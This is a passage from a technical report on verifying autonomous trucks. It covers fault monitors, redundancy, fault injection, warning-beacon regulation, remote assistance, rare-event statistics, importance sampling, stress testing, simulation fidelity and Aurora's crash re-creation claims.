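False alarms limit what an uncertainty estimate may trigger. Suppose a monitor using such an estimate flags 95% of dangerous errors and 0.1% of ordinary frames. At ten frames a second, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 hours, about one alarm in 38,000 is real. A truck cannot pull over 36 times an hour, so it should respond to an alarm by slowing down or increasing its following distance, and stop only if the alarm persists.

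A rule-based check examines the planned path before the truck follows it. It might reject any path that crosses a detected object or turns too sharply for the speed. At 65 mph, keeping sideways acceleration below 2 metres per second squared rules out any curve with a radius under about 420 metres. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found this kind of limit missing in Tucson. The same rules can later help engineers explain a decision.

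A path check that uses the planner's own list of objects will approve a path through anything missing from that list. A check with its own data source, such as raw lidar points in the lane ahead, is stronger, although spray and exhaust then cause more false alarms. A false alarm can do more harm than an unnecessary stop. For example, a rule against crossing a solid line could block a swerve that would have saved someone's life, so the check needs exceptions for the rules the truck may break in an emergency.

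The last kind of monitor hands control to a simpler controller. Researchers call this arrangement a simplex architecture. The main planner, which contains learned models, drives as long as the simple controller could still bring the truck to a safe stop. Engineers can verify the simple controller thoroughly because it does little more than keep the lane and brake.

Deciding when to switch to the simple controller is difficult. Suppose a truck is travelling at 65 mph on a dry road, the handover takes half a second, and the truck then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 120 metres to stop from the start of the handover. If the monitor switches only when a stationary vehicle is 100 metres ahead, the truck hits it at about 28 mph, even if the simple controller works correctly.

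In traffic, a truck often follows a car at much less than 120 metres. A monitor that allowed for the car stopping instantly would constantly take control and brake hard in front of the vehicles behind. The developer therefore has to assume a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, and the proof that the simple controller is safe holds only if that assumption is true. The proof also depends on the sensors, because a verified controller can still drive into a vehicle that they don't report.

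### When the backup fails too

After a monitor finds a fault, the truck must still be able to steer and brake. Aurora lists redundant steering, braking, power management, motion management, energy storage, communication and computing. It says the risk of a main system and its backup failing at the same time for the same reason is very small, but gives no figure.

Suppose each of two computers fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both computers will fail in the same hour is 1 in 10,000 squared, or 1 in 100 million. If 2% of failures instead have a cause that disables both computers, the joint rate is 2% of 1 in 10,000, or about 2 in a million per hour, which is 200 times as high.

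A fleet of 200 trucks that each drive 20 hours a day drives about 1.46 million hours a year. If the two computers on each truck failed independently, the fleet would have a truck lose both once in 68 years. With the shared causes, this would happen about three times a year. Adding a third computer of the same design would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it too.

A single cause can make both computers fail, such as a fault in a common power supply, blocked cooling, water in a shared connector box, or a software bug triggered in both by the same input. Engineers look for these causes by tracing everything the two channels have in common, from the battery to the technician who installed both. Using different designs removes some shared causes, but it also means that healthy computers occasionally disagree, as described earlier.

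The 2% is hard to measure. A million hours of driving would produce only about 100 failures of one computer, two of them shared, and by then the software would have changed many times. A safety case that claims a very low rate of joint failure therefore depends mainly on the search for common causes, and an assessor should examine that search before checking the multiplication.

The calculation also assumes that the truck detects the first failure immediately. If a backup failure can go undetected for up to 100 hours, there is an average 0.5% chance that the backup has already failed when the main computer fails. That alone gives a joint failure rate of 5 in 10 million per hour, fifty times the figure for independent failures. The truck therefore has to test its backups regularly, even though it may not need them for years.

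Common causes also affect where the truck should stop. Suppose one computer has failed and the nearest preferred pullover is five minutes away. The chance that the other fails independently on the way is about 1 in 120,000. If a truck standing on a busy shoulder is hit once in 50,000 hours, and recovery takes an hour, stopping there immediately is riskier than driving to the pullover. But if overheating disabled the first computer, it might disable the second within minutes. Even a 1% chance of that far outweighs the risk on the shoulder, so the truck should stop at the first safe place. The truck's response should therefore depend on why the computer failed.

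### Breaking things on purpose

Real faults are too rare to show that the chain works, so engineers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They cut a sensor's power, delay its messages, corrupt its data or disable a computer, then record whether the truck detected the fault, how long each stage took and where the truck ended up. The bit flips described earlier test a computer in the same way.

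Aurora tried its system in simulation before demonstrating it on the road in 2022. Aurora reported that in the demonstration a truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed down and pulled over. According to Aurora's *capability spotlight fault management*, the truck in the road tests looked for a place with a wide enough shoulder and stopped there, and then the operator in the cab took over and merged back onto the highway. Aurora says its trucks completed dozens of these tests every day.

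At 36 tests a day, a developer would have about 3,000 results in twelve weeks. If none failed, it could claim with 95% confidence that the truck mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults like those injected. That rate may not apply to real faults, because engineers inject faults they have thought of, usually one at a time and with a clear start. On the road, a wire may work loose over a week, and a power problem may disturb three sensors by different amounts.

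A good set of tests therefore varies the driving situation and the load as well as the fault. Testing 200 faults in ten situations (such as merging, a bend or a work zone) with three loads gives 6,000 combinations. Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop rigs can run them all, a test track can run the most dangerous, and road tests can check the rigs' predictions of the truck's behaviour. Some tests should inject a second fault during the pullover, and some should feed the monitor a false report that a working lidar has failed. Stopping is too weak a pass criterion, because a truck that stops in the middle lane would meet it.

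Unplanned faults are valuable evidence because testers didn't select them. Aurora's *Prioritizing Safety* describes a truck that burst a tyre, recognised the problem and stopped on the shoulder. One success is little evidence of how often the truck would manage this, but it does show that the truck could detect and respond to an unplanned fault with real vibration and a real change in handling.

### When the fallback does the harm

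The clearest example of a harmful fallback comes from a robotaxi. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, braked and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of the lane after a side impact, which would have been sensible after a minor collision with another car. A side camera recorded the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.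 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar collision.

The car detected the collision but misdiagnosed it. It then carried out the manoeuvre as designed, which made the outcome worse. Fault injection would have revealed this problem only if the engineers had tested the case of a person under the car and had counted moving off as a failure.

A truck has more trouble than a car detecting such a collision. A 4,000-pound car that hits an 80-kilogram person at 65 mph loses about 1.2 metres per second of speed. A loaded truck loses about 0.06 metres per second, which is hard to tell from the effect of a bump in the road. The truck's cab and trailer are also high enough off the ground that someone could be underneath, out of view of the side cameras.

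Aurora says its trucks detect collisions, alert a remote specialist on impact and, after coming to a complete stop, enter a state that prevents any further movement. This would prevent a second movement like the one in San Francisco, provided the truck recognises the impact. But a truck that locks itself in a freeway lane after hitting a strip of tyre tread seriously endangers the traffic behind it. Neither "always clear the lane" nor "never move after a collision" is safe in every situation. The safety case has to show that the truck can distinguish collisions after which it should clear the lane from those after which it should stay still, or that somebody can look under it before it moves.

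### Warning the traffic behind a stopped truck

American rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes, including one about 100 feet behind the truck. Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to accept flashing amber beacons high on the cab instead.

FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. Its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024) reviews the two studies that Aurora and its fellow applicant, Waymo, submitted. In Waymo's study, 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a test track. At a curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers recognised the truck when beacons were used, compared with 12 of 12 when triangles were used. In Aurora's study, over 7,000 vehicles passed a truck on Interstate 45. Slightly more drivers responded to the beacons than to triangles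 overall, but fewer did in five of the eight settings, and the beacons were on for only about 64 minutes.

If the two devices were equally visible, a gap as large as that between 9 and 12 in the triangles' favour would still occur about one time in nine. The result therefore shows neither that beacons are worse nor that they are as good, and the applicants had to show that they are as good. FMCSA also pointed out that neither study had included a stopped truck with no warning device. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether drivers were reacting to the beacons or just to the truck.

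Aurora applied again in April 2026, citing the same two studies and some experience under temporary waivers. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption From Aurora* (2026), 34 trucks covered over 500,000 miles in three months, and their beacons were on for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no malfunctions and no collisions with trucks stopped with their beacons on. Some of those miles must have been supervised, since Aurora had driven fewer than 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June.

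For the beacons, hours matter more than miles, and ten hours is so short that a device that did nothing would almost certainly have had no collisions either. At 95% confidence, ten hours without a collision rules out only rates above about one collision every three hours.

FMCSA granted the exemption on 7 October 2026 to any operator of Level 4 trucks that notifies the agency and meets the conditions. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the beacons must come on within five minutes, that the hazard lights must keep flashing, and that operators must report relevant crashes within five days and submit annual reports. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026) adds that the beacons need a redundant power supply, a point on which the earlier application had offered no evidence.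 It also reports that the agency now cited studies in which drivers who saw beacons began to brake or change lanes farther from the truck.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, objects that beacons cannot replace triangles on curves and hills, in bad weather or behind every type of trailer. A truck driver quoted in the association's magazine, Land Line, in *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026), argued that triangles provide distance as well as visibility. A triangle 100 feet behind the trailer is about 160 feet nearer to approaching traffic than a beacon on the cab, a distance a car at 65 mph covers in 1.7 seconds. A bright beacon visible from far away can more than make up for this on a straight road, but not just past a bend or the crest of a hill, where a driver would have moved the triangles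 farther back.

According to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026), OOIDA also complained that Aurora had described no backup for a failure that disables the lights as well. A single electrical fault could stop the truck and turn off its beacons, whereas a warning triangle needs no electricity. Redundant power reduces this common-cause risk, but the developer still has to show that the two supplies do not share a fuse, a cable route or a battery compartment.

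FMCSA conceded that beacons might not work as expected on a truck lying on its side. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the agency's answer that triangles also fall over or go unplaced, and that it had "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often. The comparison is fair, and beacons have an advantage in the first minutes, before a human driver would have set anything out. They also spare people from walking along a freeway. But in 2024 the agency had demanded evidence that beacons and triangles are equally safe, and a lack of data does not meet that demand.

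Firm evidence on the beacons may arrive only after thousands of trucks depend on them. At the rate of that three-month period, 200 trucks would have their beacons on for about 235 hours a year. Aurora expects to run 30,000 trucks by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026), and a fleet of that size would have them on for about 35,000 hours a year. Until there is better data, a developer can reduce its reliance on the beacons by choosing stopping places away from bends and crests, and by sending someone to the truck quickly.

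### What a person at a distance can do

A stopped truck often needs human judgement to get going again. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* describes how its specialists help. The specialist receives the truck's sensor feeds, its state and a description of the fault, and confirms that the truck has stopped safely. If the fault can be cleared remotely, the specialist clears it. The truck then checks that its systems are back to normal, signals and looks for a gap in the traffic. Specialists can also advise on an unusual road closure or talk to the police.

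Remote specialists cannot respond in time to hazards that develop within seconds. If a specialist needs ten seconds to open the feeds and understand the scene, a truck at 65 mph travels 290 metres in that time. Specialists also cannot change a tyre, scrape ice off a lens or set out a warning triangle. They usually start looking because the truck has sent a request for help, and it will not send one for a hazard it has failed to detect.

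A specialist may also give the truck wrong advice. Aurora says the truck follows a specialist's suggestion only when it can do so safely. This is a sensible safeguard against a careless click, but the truck checks for safety using the same perception system that may have caused the problem. If it cannot detect a person lying beneath the trailer, it will accept an instruction to move off. To restart a truck after a collision, the specialist needs a view that does not depend on the truck's list of detected objects, and perhaps someone at the roadside.

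Aurora lists redundant communication, but its safety report does not say what a truck does when the link is lost. In a sound design, the truck can always stop without the link. If the link fails during a pullover, the truck completes the manoeuvre alone. If it fails while the truck is waiting for approval to restart, the truck stays where it is with its beacons on, and the company sends someone to its last known position.

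It is harder to decide what a healthy truck should do when it loses contact on the open road. If trucks stopped at every dropout, they would collect on the shoulders of stretches where nobody could contact them. But if a truck kept driving indefinitely, nobody could warn it of a flooded road ahead or ground it after a fault appeared elsewhere in the fleet. A developer could let the truck continue for a fixed time, long enough to cross the known gaps in coverage, and then have it stop at the next preferred pullover. The safety case should state that time and show, from measurements along the route, how often trucks lose contact for longer.

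Common causes need as much attention in staffing as they do in the computers, because one event can leave many trucks needing help at once. Suppose each of 200 trucks asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes five minutes. Five specialists can easily handle the average load, which keeps fewer than two of them busy. But if a hailstorm stops 60 trucks at once, the last one waits close to an hour before anyone looks at it. A network outage could cut off the same 60 trucks from the specialists. In either case, each truck has to be safe where it stands until help arrives, so the developer should test whether it stays safe during a long wait as well as whether it stops safely.

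## Covering rare events before launch

A hailstorm like the one that stranded 60 trucks in the last example may hit a given route only once in several years. A developer cannot wait for such a storm before launch, or for a person lying in the lane at night or a driver going the wrong way on the freeway. It has to list these events, test the truck on them, mostly in simulation, and estimate how much the list leaves out.

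Aurora sorts scenarios into three classes by how often its trucks meet them. It turns common road events into simulations. It does the same for events its trucks have met only rarely, then varies the details to get many tests from each encounter. For events its trucks have never met, engineers build synthetic scenarios from NHTSA's collision taxonomy, which covers every type of collision that police report for human-driven vehicles. According to Aurora's *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023), the company was then creating tens of thousands of tests for the two rarer classes.

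### Finding the scenarios

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention. Rarity depends on fleet size, since an event that one truck meets once in 50 years will happen four times a year in a fleet of 200. The paper also distinguishes edge cases, in which one condition is extreme, such as very thick fog, from corner cases, in which ordinary conditions combine. Moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a car braking suddenly are all routine, but a truck may seldom meet all four at once.

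The hazard analysis identifies some of these situations, but it tends to produce long lists in which few entries are both rare and dangerous. Experienced drivers can help sort them, because someone with 20 years on the interstates knows how a badly loaded flatbed sways before it loses its cargo, and at which exits drivers often cut across in front of trucks.

Engineers can also search crash reports and driving logs. Crash reports show what has killed people, but only with human drivers, and they seldom give exact speeds or distances. Driving logs are far more detailed. Aurora's vehicle operators flag events worth studying, and software flags others automatically. However, an automatic search through the truck's lists of detected objects will not find an object that the truck never detected, so the operators' notes may be the only record of it.

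Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to help devise test scenarios. One model reads the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, then writes a scenario. A second model criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version. If the run exposes a weakness, the first model writes similar scenarios; otherwise it tries something different. Hodge and colleagues report finding more edge cases than baseline methods did, but their scenarios consist of obstacles and waypoints for a navigating system rather than traffic for a truck. Language models learn from what people have written, so they will probably suggest a helicopter on the highway sooner than a particular lidar's response to a wet chrome tanker.

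Hodge and colleagues describe three levels of detail for a test scenario, and a simulator can run only the third. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the truck in rain". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range and a distribution, for example a gap of 10 to 60 metres, a car up to 10 metres a second slower than the truck, and up to 7 millimetres of rain an hour. A concrete scenario fixes every value, say 22 metres, 4 metres a second and 3 millimetres an hour.

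### What "covered" can mean

A developer might claim to have covered 98% of scenarios, but the figure means little until it explains what it counted.

A developer could count the categories that have at least one test. NHTSA's taxonomy is useful for this because the developer did not write it and cannot quietly omit difficult categories. But a test of a cut-in at 60 metres on a dry road counts the same as one at 15 metres in the rain. The taxonomy also has no category for crashes that only a machine would cause, because it is based on crashes involving human drivers.

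Counting parameter ranges is stricter, but eight quantities with ten values each make 100 million combinations. Engineers often settle for testing every pair of values at least once, which takes fewer than 200 tests in this case. This finds failures that need two conditions but can easily miss one that needs rain, a bend, traffic and sudden braking together. Failures can also fall between the chosen values. If engineers test gaps in 10-metre steps and the planner fails only within a band 3 metres wide, they have a 70% chance of missing it.

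The third option is exposure, the share of real driving that the tested scenarios represent. If a type of event made up 500 of the last 100,000 in the logs, testing it adds half a percentage point to coverage. Exposure comes closest to risk because it gives the most weight to the events the truck will meet most often. But it doesn't account for severity, so 99.9% coverage could leave out the one event in a thousand that kills someone. It also leaves open how much driving consists of events that are not in the logs.

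### Estimating what nobody has seen

Suppose trucks have logged 100,000 notable events and engineers have sorted them into types. Twelve types, including a loose horse and an overturned boat trailer, occur only once. The engineers want to know how likely the next event is to be of a type they have never seen.

While trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet seen, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. Here that is 12 in 100,000, or 1.2 in 10,000.

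This works because an event in the log would have been new to the other 99,999 only if it is the sole example of its type. That is true of 12 events, so the next event should have about a 12 in 100,000 chance of being a new type.

If 200 trucks each drive 20 hours a day and meet one notable event an hour, a 1.2 in 10,000 chance that an event is of a new type means the fleet will meet a new type about every two days. Most of these events will do no harm, because a truck can often cope with something it has never met, so the formula's estimate is not a crash rate.

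*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that appear in a data set too few times for a model to be reliable in them. The same method of removing one event applies. If nine types occurred exactly twice, removing any one of their 18 events would leave its type with only one occurrence in the log. Types seen at most once would then account for about 30 events in 100,000, or 3 in 10,000.

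These estimates assume that events are independent and that their probabilities never change. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) sets up the problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. On the road, one flood can produce 40 flooded-lane events in an afternoon, and none of them will count as a type seen once. Engineers should record that flood as a single event. They also need a new estimate for each new route and season, since a log from a Texas summer can't be used to estimate how often trucks will meet black ice.

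The result also varies by chance. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies the formula to a clustering algorithm, warns that its estimates are especially unsteady in small samples. Even in a log of 100,000 events, 12 is a small count. If it varies as counts of rare events usually do, the long-run average could be from about 6 to 21, so a cautious developer would claim no better than 2.1 in 10,000.

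A less obvious weakness is that the estimate depends on how engineers define a type. If they file every object under "obstacle in lane", no type occurs just once and the estimate is zero, but if they describe every event in full detail, all 100,000 are unique and the estimate is 100%. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of types and ask whether engineers finalized it before counting.

The log must also contain the rare events. Trucks do not record objects they fail to detect, so the surprises that matter most are the most likely to be missing. This is a good reason to build the log from supervised drives.

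### Measuring a one-in-a-million failure

Putting cut-ins on the list does not show how often the truck mishandles one. Suppose it hits the other vehicle once in a million cut-ins. A fleet of 200 trucks that each meet five cut-ins an hour, 20 hours a day, would meet 20,000 a day and hit a vehicle about every 50 days.

The simplest way to measure such a rate is plain Monte Carlo simulation. Engineers draw cut-ins at random, as often as each kind occurs on the road, and count the collisions. With n runs and a failure probability p, the relative standard error of the estimate is

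√((1 − p) / (n × p))

Estimating a collision probability p with a relative standard error of 10% takes n = 100 × (1 − p) / p independent simulation runs. If p is one in a million, that is about 100 million runs. They would produce about 100 collisions, and a count of that size typically varies by about 10 through chance.

Even then, the estimate has about a one-in-three chance of being off by more than 10%. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives a general formula for the number of runs needed for higher confidence. By that formula, getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes two billion runs. The usual normal approximation is less conservative and gives about 384 million.

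Nearly all these runs go on cut-ins that any planner would survive. In importance sampling, engineers simulate the dangerous ones far more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability that the road produces scenario x, and g(x) the probability that the engineers simulate it. Let c(x) be 1 if the truck collides and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

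p = Σ f(x) c(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × c(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the simulated scenarios, in which each collision counts as its weight, f(x) / g(x), instead of 1. If engineers simulate a scenario 10,000 times as often as it occurs, a collision in it counts as 1/10,000.

In an invented example, every collision happens when a car cuts in less than 12 metres ahead on a wet road. One in 10,000 cut-ins meets these conditions, and the truck fails in 1% of those, so the overall collision rate is one in a million cut-ins. The engineers simulate only the cut-ins that meet these conditions, so each run has a weight of 1/10,000. They can expect 100 collisions in 10,000 runs, while plain simulation would need 100 million runs to produce as many. Those collisions have a total weight of 0.01, and dividing that by 10,000 runs gives one in a million. The earlier formula, with 1% in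 place of p, gives 9,900 runs for a 10% error.

The saving depends on the collisions having similar weights. If one of the 100 collisions had a weight of 1/100, it would count as much as 100 ordinary ones, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether that scenario was sampled. The weights also depend on f(x), which engineers usually estimate from logs. If short, wet cut-ins are three times as common on the road as in the logs, the true failure rate is three times the estimate.

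The worst error comes from a failure mode that the sampling leaves out. Suppose the truck also fails at dusk on dry roads, when a car towing an unlit flatbed cuts in and the software tracks only the car. This causes four more collisions per million cut-ins, so the true rate is five in a million. Engineers who simulate only short, wet cut-ins will still estimate one in a million, with an error bar of 10%. More of the same runs will shrink the error bar but won't correct the estimate.

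*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that a sampler that misses one region of failures can underestimate the failure rate without any warning, because its measured error will probably look fine. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions, where one sampling method missed the third and produced a biased estimate. The researchers could detect the bias because they had the answer from 100 million plain runs, which importance sampling is meant to avoid.

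A common precaution is to draw some of the scenarios, say 10%, at the frequencies found on the road. No weight can then exceed 10, and the estimate is correct on average. But only 1,000 of 10,000 runs would be drawn this way, with a 0.4% chance of including the flatbed failure. If it did turn up, that one collision would add 1 in 1,000 to an estimate of about one in a million, and the engineers would know something was wrong, but otherwise they would see nothing unusual.

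Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the exact rate. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, though it may also include safe cases. A poorly trained network therefore makes the truck look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error in a safety case. The guarantee holds only if worse conditions never prevent a collision that would otherwise happen, and driving can violate that assumption. For example, a planner might brake too late for a car 15 metres ahead but avoid one at 12 metres by swerving.

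### Searching for failures

Engineers can search for unknown failures using adaptive stress testing, in which a program learns by trial and error to make the truck crash. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues from Stanford University and Torc tried this on a commercial truck planner.

In the team's simulations, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and at every step a program shifts the car's position as the truck perceives it. The program scores better for shifts that are likely under the assumed sensor errors. It loses points if a run ends without a collision, and loses more the farther the truck stayed from the car. The assumed errors grow with distance, and for a car 100 metres ahead their standard deviation along the road is 3 metres. The team also tried a diffusion model, the type of model behind many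 image generators. It generates sequences of position errors, retrains on the 30% that brought the truck closest to a collision, and repeats.

| Method | Test runs | Collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0 | |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | About 284 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 9 | $0.52 |

The 284 collisions, or 95%, show how well the program learned to cause crashes over 1,000 training runs, not how often the system fails. Only the plain runs bear on the failure rate, and no collisions in 2,000 runs rules out only rates above about 1 in 670. Those runs took about 47 seconds each, so 100 million would take one such machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million in rent, for one kind of scenario and one build of the software.

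The search also tends to find the same crash repeatedly, which researchers call mode collapse. Warner and colleagues sorted 300 of the stress-test failures by error pattern and found three groups. Errors along the road mattered more than errors to the side. The diffusion model found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and arose from more plausible errors.

The team judged that braking could not have prevented four of those nine collisions, because the truck would have needed to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared. They attributed the other five to the planner. A loaded truck that can manage only 4 metres per second squared, as in the earlier worked examples, might not have avoided some of those five either.

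The model assumes that the error at each moment is unrelated to the one before. But a sensor mounted two degrees off is wrong in the same direction in every frame. The search can produce that pattern, but the model will assign it a probability near zero. Engineers who use these probabilities to decide which failures to fix first could therefore leave a common one until last.

Searching for failures and measuring their rate work best together. Engineers can use the collisions found in a search to decide which scenarios to oversample, then use importance sampling to estimate the collision rate. That estimate will still be too low if the search missed a way of failing, which is more likely when the search keeps finding the same crash.

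### When a simulation counts as evidence

Even a rate from 100 million perfect calculations describes only a simulated truck. How much it reveals about a real truck depends partly on which components the simulation included. Warner and colleagues gave the planner a list of object positions with errors added, instead of camera images. Their results can show that a planner is weak, but not whether the perception software would recognise an overturned tanker.

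To test perception in rare events, the developer needs sensor data. Aurora takes most of its perception tests from real recordings labelled by specialists, while it develops sensor simulation for uncommon, high-risk scenes. It also reruns encounters from the road with simulated camera, lidar and radar data. Simulated data can look realistic to a person and still change what the software detects, so the developer should build a simulated copy of a recorded scene, run the same software on both and compare the detections. If the software detects a dark trailer at 180 metres in the recording but at 240 metres in the simulation, simulated tests of that scene give the truck an extra 60 metres, or about two seconds at 65 mph, that it will not have on the road.

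Simulated drivers can be misleading too. If they all brake promptly to let the truck merge, merging will look safer than it is, because some real drivers are looking at a phone and some speed up to close the gap. Aurora says it drives on public roads partly to see how people respond to its trucks, for example whether they understand that a truck is about to merge. A developer can check its simulated traffic against its logs by comparing following distances, reaction times and how often drivers give way. The averages should match, but it matters more that the simulation reproduces rare, reckless driving.

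The best check on the whole simulator is to run the same concrete scenario several times both in simulation and on a test track. Suppose that in 20 such pairs the real truck stops on average 3 metres farther on than the simulated one, and at worst 7 metres farther. The developer should then reject any simulated test that the truck passed by less than 7 metres.

Some developers, including Waabi, have published claims about how realistic their simulators are. A single percentage for realism needs careful reading. For example, a simulator might be described as 99.5% realistic because the simulated truck ends up 15 centimetres from the real one after travelling 30 metres in about a second. If the gap comes from a steady error in acceleration, it grows with the square of the time. After five seconds, about as long as an emergency lasts, the two trucks would be 3.75 metres apart, which is wider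 than a lane. The percentage would also not measure how realistically the simulator models sensors or other drivers.

Low-fidelity simulation can still be useful. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which it exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. When a simulated truck crashes, engineers can investigate and try to reproduce the crash on a track, so a false alarm only wastes time. A simulation without crashes deserves much less trust, because the result counts only where someone has compared the simulator with reality. That comparison is hardest for rare events. Nobody can stage a head-on encounter with a wrong-way driver at full speed, though engineers can separately check how early the truck detects an oncoming car and how a loaded trailer behaves in a swerve.

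### People lying in the road

Some rare events are too hard to simulate convincingly but safe enough to stage. Aurora classifies pedestrians by posture (standing, crouching or lying down) and by location (off the road, near a vehicle or in the lane). The lower the person is and the closer to the lane, the rarer and more dangerous the case. Aurora had not observed the rarest cases on public roads, so it collects data on test tracks with people lying parallel, perpendicular and diagonal to the lane.

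By a rough calculation, a standing adult 250 metres away takes up about 0.4 degrees of the sensors' vertical view, while someone lying down, perhaps 30 centimetres high, takes up about 0.07 degrees. A strip of burst tyre is not much lower. The truck cannot brake hard for every such strip, so the software has to tell a person from a piece of tyre in time to stop.

Aurora uses these recordings as training data, so an assessor should ask which ones the engineers kept out of training. A fair test needs people, clothing, road surfaces and lighting that the training data did not include. There are also few staged tests. If the truck stopped for all of 300 different people lying in the road, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 under the same conditions. Track tests don't measure how often people lie on Interstate 45, so the developer has to get that figure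 from crash records.

### Twenty-nine fatal crashes

Aurora's best-known simulation result comes from its August 2023 letter to shareholders. From the available details, the company counted 32 fatal collisions involving a tractor-trailer between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that set off the crash. Engineers simulated those 29 with Aurora's system driving that vehicle and concluded that none of the collisions would have happened.

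The choice of cases explains much of this result. The driver who starts a crash has usually made a mistake, such as drifting out of the lane or failing to notice stopped traffic. A replacement that stays awake and keeps its lane avoids the crash almost automatically. Avoiding a crash that someone else starts is much harder.

Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its robotaxi system in place of 52 drivers who initiated a crash and 39 who had to respond. The system avoided every collision as the initiator. As the responder, it prevented an estimated 82% and reduced the severity of another 10%. Aurora's 29 simulations include only the initiator role, which is easier.

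Aurora has not published how many of the 29 initiating vehicles were trucks. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) shows one re-creation in which Aurora's system stops before hitting a truck, so the vehicle it replaced may not have been a truck. If some of the 29 were cars, the result is not a count of deaths that automated trucks would have prevented.

Engineers also had to fill in many missing details. Urmson (2023), Aurora's chief executive, told Congress that the company had worked from "available" collision details, which seldom include exact speeds. Aurora has not published a list of the cases or the values it assumed, and it has not said whether the simulations included its perception software. That matters because Beuse credits the result partly to the truck's powerful sensors. If the simulator gave the planner every object's position, Aurora assumed good sensing instead of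 testing it.

Beuse adds that engineers varied the speeds and positions in these crashes and that the system consistently performed well. The number of variations it failed would be more informative than the 29 successes. Even if the simulator were perfect and the crashes were a random sample, 29 successes out of 29 would not rule out a failure rate of one in ten for such crashes.

The claim has lost its caveats as people have repeated it. A correction to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) explains that only 29 of the 32 crashes were relevant to Aurora's operations. In *Driverless, not ruleless*, Interiano (2026) argues for federal legislation without mentioning the 32 crashes or the initiating role. He writes that "autonomous trucks" would have avoided all 29 crashes, although the simulations tested one company's software in 2023. Aurora has since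 replaced its software and its trucks, and none of its later accounts mentions rerunning the simulations.

A later study, Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), was more careful. Engineers re-created 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County, California, and placed the system in both initiating and reacting roles. The company concluded only that its system would not have caused any of them. This is a weaker claim than saying the system would have avoided them, because a truck can be in a fatal crash that it did not cause. Aurora also disclosed that engineers had varied details from the police reports, so the simulated crashes may differ from the real ones.

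Both studies began with crashes that humans had, so neither could reveal the crashes an automated truck might have on trips that human drivers complete safely. Phantom braking, in which a vehicle brakes hard for an object that isn't there, could cause such crashes. Missy Cummings, who studied crashes of self-driving vehicles, told Land Line that phantom braking worried her especially in trucks. Nearly half the crashes in her data were rear-end collisions, about twice the share among human drivers.

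Suppose trucks drove a billion miles between Dallas and Houston in those five years, and that an automated truck brakes hard for no reason once in 10,000 miles. If one in 2,000 of these brakings leads to a fatal rear-end collision, automated trucks driving the same distance would cause 50 fatal crashes while avoiding the original 29. The re-creations would show none of the 50. Replaying a million miles of uneventful driving through the software would show about 100 false brakings, enough to estimate their rate to within about 10%.

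## Making decisions explainable and testing the explanations

An engineer who finds 100 false brakings in a replay still has to work out what the truck was braking for. Other people also need to know the cause of a decision, but in different forms and at different speeds:

| Who | What they need to know | What they can use | How long they can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote specialist | Why the truck stopped or asked for help | One line of text beside the live camera images | Seconds |
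| Police officer at the roadside | Whether the truck might move, and whom to call | A light signal and a phone number | Under a minute |
| Engineer fixing a fault | Which component went wrong, and on what input | The full recording and a way to rerun it | Hours or days |
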